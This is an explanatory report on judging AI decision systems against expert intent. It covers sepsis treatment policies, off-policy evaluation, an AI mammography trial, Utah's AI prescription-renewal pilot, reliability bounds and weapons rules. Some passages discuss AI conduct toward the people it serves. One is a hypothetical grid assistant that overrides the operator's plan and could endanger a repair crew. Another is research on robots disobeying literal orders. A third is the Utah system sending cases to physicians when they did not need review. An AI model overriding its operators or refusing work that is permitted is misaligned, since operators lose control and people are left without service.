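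Asking a system to explain a decision is quick, but the explanation may not give its actual reasons. Plunkett and colleagues trained language models to report their own decision weights, and the models were still wrong about many of them. Assessors can get better evidence by changing one fact and running the case again, although this tests only the reasons they think to check. For example, they could swap the hospital and the factory between feeders and see whether the protection follows the hospital. To find out why Hawk held an aircraft low, an instructor could remove the aircraft above it and see whether Hawk then lets it climb.

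## What if the system departs from the expert but serves the expert's goal better?

Suppose the invented grid operator decides to relieve the overloaded line by cutting off the factory. The AI system instead closes a switch that sends some of the power over a second line. The overload ends, and both the hospital and the factory keep their supply, so the system has served the operator's goal better than the operator's own plan would have. But if a repair crew was working on the second line, and the operator knew this only from a phone call, closing the switch could have killed someone.

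A system shows action agreement if it does what the expert would have done, and outcome agreement if its action brings about what the expert wanted. It can show one without the other whenever the expert has the right goal but a poor way of reaching it.

The argument for judging a system by outcomes is that the operator cares about which customers have electricity, not which switch closes. If experts' actions are the standard, every improvement on them counts as an error. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, show that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers and serves the person's preferences can always do better than one that follows literal orders. They also study how the robot's performance degrades when its model of what the person cares about is wrong. They suggest that robots should sometimes disobey but err on the side of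 obedience.

The case for judging a system by its actions is that experts' choices often respect unwritten limits, such as keeping power off a line where people are working. A supervisor can also compare the system's actions with the expert's without waiting to see whether a patient lives.

Outcome agreement is closer to what the expert wants, so it is the better target in principle. But using it requires showing that a particular departure from the expert's choice is an improvement, which is difficult.

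### The result nobody sees

If the operator cuts off the factory, nobody learns what would have happened had the power gone over the second line. Similarly, a doctor who gives a patient a drug never sees how that patient would have done without it at that moment. Statisticians call this unseen result a counterfactual. One good result therefore can't show that the system's choice was better than the expert's, which might have worked just as well.

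Comparing different patients helps only if they are alike in the ways that matter. In this invented example, doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients:

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Less ill | 8 of 100 (8%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All | 168 of 500 (34%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, yet patients who get it die almost twice as often overall. Severity is a confounder, a factor that affects both the treatment and the result. If the records include the confounder, researchers can compare patients who match on it. Otherwise, an algorithm that learns from the totals will advise against a drug that saves lives.

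Average results also don't show what is best for one person. According to *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026), randomized trials in sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, found no difference in outcomes between giving more and less intravenous fluid. Some patients may well benefit from more fluid and others from less. The project uses machine learning to predict which strategy suits each patient, but the evidence for any one patient has to come from other people.

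### Estimating a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of past decisions to estimate how well a different policy would have done. Researchers can therefore examine a treatment policy without exposing patients to it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain a common method called importance weighting, which counts a record more heavily if the new policy would have been likely to make the same decisions. For a patient with T decisions, the weight is:

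w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) ÷ π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) ÷ π_old(a_T|s_T)]

Here s is the patient's recorded condition at each step, a is the treatment the patient received, and π(a|s) is the probability that a policy chooses that treatment in that condition. The old policy is the clinicians' and the new one is the system's. If R is each patient's outcome score and N is the number of patients, then:

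estimated value of the new policy = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) ÷ N

If the new policy picks one treatment at each step, with no randomness, a single mismatch with the clinician's choice makes a record's weight zero. Suppose clinicians chose the policy's treatment half the time at each of ten steps. On average, only one record in 1,024 matches at every step (½ to the tenth power), and that record has a weight of 1,024.

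A hospital with 10,240 records would have about ten that match. If two of those ten patients died, the estimated death rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 56%. If 13 records matched and all 13 patients survived, the formula would give an impossible survival rate of 130%. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N, but it introduces some bias, and the estimate would still be based on only 13 patients.

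The method works much better for small changes. If clinicians had chosen the system's action 90% of the time, about 35% of the records would match throughout. Old records are therefore least informative about the large departures from expert practice that might matter most.

Gottesman and colleagues tried these methods on a policy for treating sepsis. Every four hours, the policy chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients' stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. In one analysis, a policy of never giving either treatment seemed to beat all the others. However, the only patients who matched it were those who had received neither treatment, and they were at lower risk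 from the start.

Even with plenty of matching records, the method assumes that the records contain every important confounder, which no statistical test can confirm. In the grid example, the phone call about the repair crew influenced the operator's choice and would have affected the result, but it isn't in any database.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The researchers developed it with records of 17,083 intensive care admissions, scoring survival as 100 points and death as −100. They evaluated it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, using weighted importance sampling. The estimated average score was 84.5 for the system's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' decisions.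 The system would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the clinicians.

Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the gap widened. Such a pattern can wrongly suggest that the system knew better than the doctors, as Gottesman and colleagues had already shown. They plotted mortality against the same kind of dose gap for their own sepsis policy and got a similar U-shaped curve. They then got much the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Very sick patients receive large doses and often die, so their doses are far from almost any modest recommendation, good or bad.

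Three of the AI Clinician's developers and some of these critics wrote a short guide for readers of such studies, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019). It recommends asking whether the system had all the information that influenced the clinicians, how many patients the estimate is really based on, and whether the system will behave as intended in use. These questions apply to the AI Clinician, although the guide is not an audit of it. The AI Clinician used up to 72 hours of data per patient, which allows up to 18 decisions, and a patient's record can stop matching the system's recommendations at any of them.

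The critics' own experiments also show why it is reasonable to be suspicious when a system departs from experts. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The algorithm had no records of what happens to such patients without treatment, so the data could not correct its estimate that doing little might be better.

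The 2018 evidence could not distinguish a better policy from a worse one with much confidence, so this criticism does not show that the AI Clinician's advice was bad. Komorowski and colleagues called for clinical trials. According to its registry entry, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* study is meant to test whether the system can run in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units, in preparation for a large randomized trial. The entry lists the study as not yet enrolling.

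### When to start vasopressin

Newer work addresses a narrower question, which makes the evidence easier to judge. In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low, and patients usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used records of 3,608 patients in California to learn a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin. They tested it on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

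The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. When clinicians' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death were 19% lower (95% interval, 9% to 27%). Three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin above a certain dose of norepinephrine, did worse than the clinicians.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also estimated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. The estimate, called an E-value, was 1.46, which means the confounder would have to change both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a factor of 1.46. That isn't a large effect in intensive care, and the records did not include, for example, where the infection was or how soon doctors dealt with its source.

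The result also depended on design choices. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they weighted every part of the reward equally. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function and other measures, so its weights are a judgement about what doctors want. Because the finding changes with those weights, it can't establish whether the rule serves the doctors' goal.

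In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study doesn't show the algorithm decides better than clinicians. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that earlier randomized trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials didn't test this timing rule, so the rule could still be right.

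A high E-value would not have settled the matter either. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Rhee evaluated the policies with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total reward a policy would collect. One policy appeared slightly better than the doctors' decisions, by 0.0101 on the study's scale, with an E-value of about 18.

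Rhee then subtracted the result predicted by each patient's condition on arrival from their actual result. The improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the reward had reflected patients' initial severity. The E-value did not reveal this because it concerns hidden confounders, and severity was in the records. The correction may also remove about a quarter of any real benefit, but here it removed three-quarters of the apparent benefit.

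*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) compared such predictions with how the policies performed on 30 virtual diabetes patients. Many researchers average hospital records into fixed blocks of time, as the AI Clinician's developers did with four-hour blocks. In real intensive care records, the paper found that this often made an insulin change seem to come before the blood sugar reading that had prompted it. In the simulation, evaluations on data averaged over two or four hours predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Evaluations that kept the original timing were reasonably accurate, so researchers can avoid this particular error.

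### Measuring the outcome in a randomized trial

A randomized trial avoids most of these problems. It assigns patients to the new policy at random, so in a large trial the two groups should be similar even in ways that nobody recorded. The comparison group then shows, on average, what would have happened without the new policy.

Few treatment policies learned from records have reached that stage. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of them and found that only three, on diabetes, Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery, had tested a policy prospectively in people. Trials are easier to justify when a poor choice does little harm. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) report a large trial of this kind in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*.

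Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomized trials of other kinds of decision software, with about 100,000 patients in all. The software improved some part of the process in eight trials, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was getting worse. It reduced deaths in only two, both of software that predicts or warns of danger. Improving the process therefore often made no detectable difference to whether patients lived.

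Breast cancer screening provides a much larger test of a single system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every X-ray. In AI-supported screening, the system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each X-ray and helped them spot cancers.

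| Measure | With AI support | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Their rate is a closer measure than sensitivity of what a radiologist wants to prevent. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the rate with AI support was no more than 20% higher, and they did, but the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

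Going by the published rates, AI-supported screening found about 80 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might safely have been found at the next round, or might never have caused harm. The trial is still strong evidence that AI support can replace much of the double reading without making screening worse. This evidence doesn't require knowing whether the AI system agreed with what two radiologists would have decided in each case.

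### Rare disasters and unstated limits

Even with more than 100,000 women, the comparison of interval cancers was based on about 175 cases. If the true rates equalled the observed rates, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Disasters in a control room are even harder to study. Suppose the hospital loses power in one of every 1,000 line overloads, and an AI system would halve that rate. By the same calculation, a trial would need about 47,000 overloads in each group. A hundred control rooms with 20 overloads a year each would take 47 years to supply enough for both groups, and engineers would have replaced the system long before then. A wide-area blackout would be harder still to study, because the two groups would share one grid and a failure in one could spread to the other.

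Researchers can measure something more common instead, such as minutes of overload. But then they have to show that fewer minutes of overload mean fewer disasters, and the intensive care trials show that improving a measure like this may not improve the outcome.

Even a trial large enough to measure disasters would, like an accuracy test, miss violations of a limit that nobody had thought of. If the trial counted only overloads and hospital outages, an AI system could win by repeatedly cutting power to the same poor district, though most operators would object. In medicine, Gottesman and colleagues warned in their 2019 guidelines that a system rewarded only for reaching blood pressure targets may do lasting harm by giving too much vasopressor. Counting deaths would catch some of that harm, but it would not show whether survivors could still live independently or whether a patient had asked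 not to receive a particular treatment.

Comparing the system's actions with the expert's is useful even when the outcome is the real target. Whenever their choices differ, someone can ask the expert what is wrong with the system's choice before anyone knows the result. Sometimes the expert will have no good answer, and that choice becomes a candidate for a trial. At other times the expert will give a good reason against it, such as a repair crew working on the second line.

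## What does live use show, and how much of it rules out rare failures?

Live use exposes a system to cases that no tester invented, and somebody may notice the consequences of its mistakes. Utah has been collecting this kind of evidence since January 2026, when the company Doctronic began using an AI system to renew residents' prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce the rules that normally allow only licensed professionals to do this.

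The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits what the system may do. A patient proves their identity online and uploads a photograph of the old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It may renew about 190 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but it may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

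### Three phases of review

Under the contract, physicians check less of the system's work as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The state has since made it harder to leave phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, 250 prescriptions in total used to be enough, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, 250 prescriptions spread over 190 drugs averaged little more than one each, and blood thinners could have moved to phase two based mainly on results for allergy tablets.

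The contract lists agreement between the physicians and the system as a benchmark but sets no pass mark, although the office says its clinical pilots ordinarily have to meet a numerical threshold. Without a number fixed in advance, officials could treat the same result as either a success or a warning.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July 2026 that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated prescription renewals soon (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In October, physicians were still approving every renewal, according to the Hungarian news site Origo (*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, 2026).

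### The first five months

The state published its first results in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. The system passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians thought this was appropriate in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in the rest. Counting "overly cautious" as a vote to renew, 100 requests would divide like this:

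| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information or a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| System passes the case on | 8.7 | 19.3 |

The 8.7 made the service somewhat less convenient for patients. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's office as writing that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The 6.5 matter more for safety, because from phase two onwards the patient could have the drug before any physician saw the case.

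When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case and usually disagreed with the first. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second review could only raise this figure, because it covered only the cases the first physician had not approved. Suppose the second physicians had reviewed every recommendation and, like the first, had wanted more information in 9% of cases. Both physicians would have wanted it in 3% of cases, and each would have been alone in wanting it in another 6%. The approval rate would then be 97% if one approval were enough and 85% if both were required, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be only about 0.3.

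The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports a fairer comparison, in which physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. MYCIN's first evaluations lacked this human benchmark. But in 3% of the recommended renewals in Utah, or about two in every 100 requests, neither physician accepted the recommendation.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the system would have recommended renewal in 180 of them, and the 95% interval around the 97% figure would run from about 94% to 99%.

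### What the physicians could not see

The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered, so they could spot a bad inference but not a missing fact. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists facts that a health record may contain and a pharmacy record doesn't, such as falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. Patients may not mention these things when the system asks. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical board, raised the same concern in May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

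The 91% and 97% also don't measure what happened to the patients, but the state has a little evidence about that. An update after about three months in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement between its system and its physicians no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to make the system fail found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

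A renewal can also be medically harmless and still defeat the prescribing doctor's purpose. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in for a check-up. A doctor who prescribes a drug for six months may want to see the patient after six months, even though the label doesn't mention a visit. Utah requires a visit to a clinician after a limited number of renewals, which protects some of this purpose, but the limit depends on the drug and nobody consults the original doctor.

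In March, the Stanford summary criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation, but the state has since begun such an evaluation. An outside reviewer with access to patients' full records could learn much more than another physician reading the same chat.

### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it was running. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. In The Philadelphia Inquirer, Smith gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

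The heads of the state's licensing division and AI office refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They wrote that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every refill, and they invited the board to examine the data with them. The board ratified its letter unanimously in May.

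The office's memorandum also argues, more convincingly, that many ordinary refills rest on no more information than Doctronic has. A Utah pharmacist may supply up to 30 days of many drugs in an emergency using only the pharmacy's own records, and doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with little individual review. But the memorandum concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have. It proposes that the system ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners, and that patients taking them see a physician after about 90 days. The state later removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

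The state's reply reasonably answers whether patients were in danger in April. It does not show how well the system will perform once physicians review its renewals after they are issued, or review only one in ten. Even in phase one, the protection depends on physicians noticing the system's errors.

### Would a reviewer notice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists. Each radiologist graded 50 breast X-rays, shown with suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures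 were 80% and 20%.

The exact percentages won't carry over to prescription renewals, which are a different task. But these were specialists doing their own job, and a wrong suggestion misled even the experienced ones about half the time.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* also found that physicians over-relied on wrong answers, this time from language models. It counted over-reliance whenever a physician ranked a model's wrong answer first among three. This is a weaker measure because physicians had to rank all three answers, so if all three were wrong, a wrong answer came first even if the physician would never have used it.

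In Utah, physicians review the system's decision, and the contract doesn't require them to make their own first. Under blind review, the physician would read the patient's answers and decide whether to renew before seeing the recommendation. If the state randomly assigned half the cases to blind review, it could measure how much seeing the recommendation biases physicians. Suppose physicians approved 91% of recommended renewals when they could see the recommendation, but only 80% of similar cases when they couldn't. Seeing the recommendation would account for the difference of 11 percentage points. Blind reviewers would still depend on the questions the system had asked, so for some patients the physician would need to do the interview too.

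Planted errors test the reviewers rather than the system. In airport security, software adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real luggage, and supervisors count how many the staff find. Doctronic could similarly send its reviewers some deliberately wrong recommendations, such as renewing a blood thinner for a patient who has reported black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. A program would stop these from reaching a pharmacy whatever the reviewer decided. If reviewers caught 45 of 60 planted errors, their detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 84%. However, the planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, and subtle errors are hard to invent.

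### What a clean record rules out

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a run is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% (1 in 34) |
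| 250 | 1.2% (1 in 84) |
| 1,250 | 0.24% (1 in 418) |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

So perfect results in phase one would not rule out a failure rate of one in 84, and perfect results in both fully reviewed phases would not rule out one in 418. The true rate could be far lower, but the data wouldn't show it.

Whether such a bound is good enough depends on the harm a failure would cause. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a newer Utah pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne creams and gels. Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards. A bound of 3% may be acceptable if failure means a sore face, but it would be far too high if failure meant internal bleeding.

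The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they detect only a share d, the bound becomes roughly 3/(n × d). At the 75% detection rate from the planted errors, 250 clean reviews rule out only failure rates above 1.6%.

The cases must also be independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come straight back to renew a second or third prescription. If 250 prescriptions came from 100 patients, and a patient who conceals one illness gets several bad renewals, the evidence could amount to as few as 100 independent cases, and the bound would then be 3%.

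The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In Utah, an estimated 3% of renewals were ones that neither physician accepted. Nobody has reported serious harm, but a patient who bleeds two months after an online refill may never connect the two.

Phase three makes rare failures harder to find. Physicians review only a 10% sample, so the system has to issue 300,000 renewals for them to review 30,000. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, about 30 of the 300,000 renewals would be failures, and physicians would review about three of them.

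### Failures too rare to wait for

One in 10,000 is a modest target by aviation standards. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Designers of these systems aim for about one failure per billion hours. By the same formula, demonstrating that rate requires about three billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one computer 340,000 years, or 10,000 computers 34 years.

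Having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote would get around this problem if the versions failed independently. If each failed once in 100,000 hours, two would hardly ever fail together. But Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can assume independence, because programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Measuring how often the versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the whole system.

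Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a clean record predicts. They worked in hours of operation, but the argument also suits separate cases. Suppose someone begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. After n clean cases, the chance that the next m are clean too is:

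(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

A clean record is decent evidence about a similar number of future cases, but very poor evidence about a much larger number. After 250 cases without a failure, the chance that the next 251 will also be free of failures is 50%. For the next 10,000, it is 2.4%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

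### Ways to need fewer cases

These arguments are correct about what running without failures can establish by itself. But engineers rarely start out knowing nothing about a system, and they can add three kinds of evidence.

The most natural way to learn more from live use is to combine it with prior evidence. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that a system never makes a certain mistake, and think that otherwise it makes it once in 1,000 cases. After 250 cases without the mistake, they can be 92% sure, and after 3,000, more than 99% sure. Without the prior evidence, 3,000 clean cases would only have put an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the error rate. The result depends on the rate they assume, however. If the mistake would appear only once in 5,000 cases, 3,000 clean ones raise their confidence to just 94%.

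The 90% also needs justification. A proof like the one for Rafy's grid gate could provide it if the proof's premises hold. Doctronic had much less support. Its contract cites a company study of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time and its treatment plan matched 99.2% of the time. That study tested diagnosis and treatment in urgent care, not renewals. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

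Simulation lets testers concentrate on the dangerous cases. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a patient on a blood thinner who has new signs of bleeding. If the system handles 300 simulated patients of this kind correctly, its failure rate for such patients is at most 1%, so this failure affects at most one request in 100,000. Ordinary live use would need 300,000 cases without a failure to give the same bound. Developers should therefore use simulation, but simulated patients behave as their designers expect, and the designers might not anticipate a real patient who describes black stools as an upset stomach.

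Near misses are events that could have done harm but didn't, such as a bad renewal that a pharmacist sends back. They are far more common than injuries, so they show up sooner. If 1% of renewals are bad and one bad renewal in 100 leads to serious harm, then one renewal in 10,000 leads to serious harm. A few thousand reviews are enough to measure the 1%, but the one-in-100 figure is the weak part of the estimate. Records of human prescribing might provide it, but an AI system's mistakes may be more or less harmful than a doctor's, and some disasters happen without any near misses first.

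Driverless cars show how near misses and less serious harms can add evidence. Waymo's taxis passed 100 million miles without a human driver in July 2025, short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for evidence on deaths. But injury crashes are common enough to compare with human drivers' after 100 million miles. Evidence on deaths will take longer, and passengers will be exposed to the risk while it accumulates.

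### When the system or its patients change

These calculations all assume that future cases will resemble past ones and that the same system will handle them. In Utah, neither assumption is likely to hold for long. The contract provides for training the system on feedback from patients' outcomes and for regularly updating its guidelines and safety settings. The contract's review schedule is based on the total number of patients, not the number seen by each version, so an updated system could get credit for an earlier version's clean record.

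Some updates would directly affect safety. After the physicians found the system overly cautious, Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Approval might be right for many of the 8.7 requests in 100 that the system passed on needlessly. But it also passed on 19.3 in 100 that physicians thought it should pass on, and no past result shows how many of those a less cautious version would renew. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned that companies may change such tools substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

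Much of the earlier evidence can still count after an update. Developers can run old cases through the new version and look for decisions that differ. Suppose the old version handled 30,000 cases without a failure, and the new one decides 600 of them (2%) differently. The old record still supports the unchanged decisions and limits their failures to about one in 10,000 cases, so experts can review the 600 changed decisions instead of all 30,000. If they find nothing wrong, the failure rate among changed decisions is at most about 0.5%, which adds at most one failure in 10,000 cases overall. Each bound holds with about 95% confidence, so the combined bound is about two in 10,000 with at least 90% confidence.

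This works well for a system that turns a fixed form into a decision, but less well for a chatbot, because a new version may ask questions the old patients were never asked. A language model may also give different answers to the same question. For changes like these, reviewers have to start again with new patients, at least for the drugs where a mistake could do serious harm.

A system can become more dangerous without any update if the mix of cases it handles changes. Suppose it fails once in 100 renewals of blood thinners and once in 100,000 renewals of other drugs. It then fails about once in 4,800 renewals overall if blood thinners make up 2% of them, and about once in 500 if they make up 20%.

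Doctronic hopes to add drugs to its list, including some injectables it left off for safety, and has talked to regulators in Arizona. The office's memorandum also acknowledges that nobody knows how people who choose the service differ from other patients. Early users may be unusually healthy, or may have unusually poor access to doctors. Doctronic's record is also not evidence for another company's system. Utah announced three clinical pilots in October, including a refill pilot by August AI in which, as with Doctronic, licensed prescribers will begin by checking refills before patients receive them, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

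## What do safety standards and laws require as evidence?

Utah set out the evidence it wanted from Doctronic in a contract with that company alone. Standing rules cover weapons, cars, aircraft and electricity supply, and some already mention intent. This is usually the intent of a manufacturer, or of commanders in general, rather than that of the expert on duty.

### Weapons and the commander's intentions

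US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 comes closest to requiring agreement with a responsible person's intent. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The latest edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon completes its engagements within limits on time, area and other conditions that are "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must stop the engagement or get more input from the operator.

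Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before troops receive them. At the first review, the officials check that the design keeps to those limits and accounts for risks to non-targets, consistent with the commander's and operator's intent. At the second, they look at test results, training and controls. The second review addresses intent only through the term "unintended engagement", which means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including more collateral damage than the commander's intent allows.

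The officials therefore judge most directly whether the weapon fits a commander's intent while it is still a design and no commander has a mission for it. Later tests can easily measure whether the weapon stayed within its area and time limit. But the directive doesn't describe how to record what a commander wanted in an exercise and compare the weapon's choices with it, as Shattuck did with company commanders. The armed forces could add this comparison to the operational tests the directive already requires.

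An earlier edition of the directive required testing to "ensure" these results. Scharre (2023), a defence analyst, calls the new wording softer. It is also more accurate, because no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon never fails. The directive's bigger weakness is that it doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient. It makes one official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but contains no thresholds itself. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent.

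A weapon's classification also affects how much evidence it needs, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons the armed forces field can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The assurance that a person chose the target then comes from a rule for the troops, and testing the software can't show that they follow it.

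The text may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered in June that the directive be updated within 90 days. Officials were still revising it around the time of United Nations talks in early September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a summary of Washington Post reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. At those talks, the United States and Russia removed from draft international rules a provision that would have required a person to check targets identified by AI before an attack.

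The memorandum also requires AI for national security to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. Steerability is useful, but the invented grid assistant could be steerable and still pursue an objective that omits the hospital.

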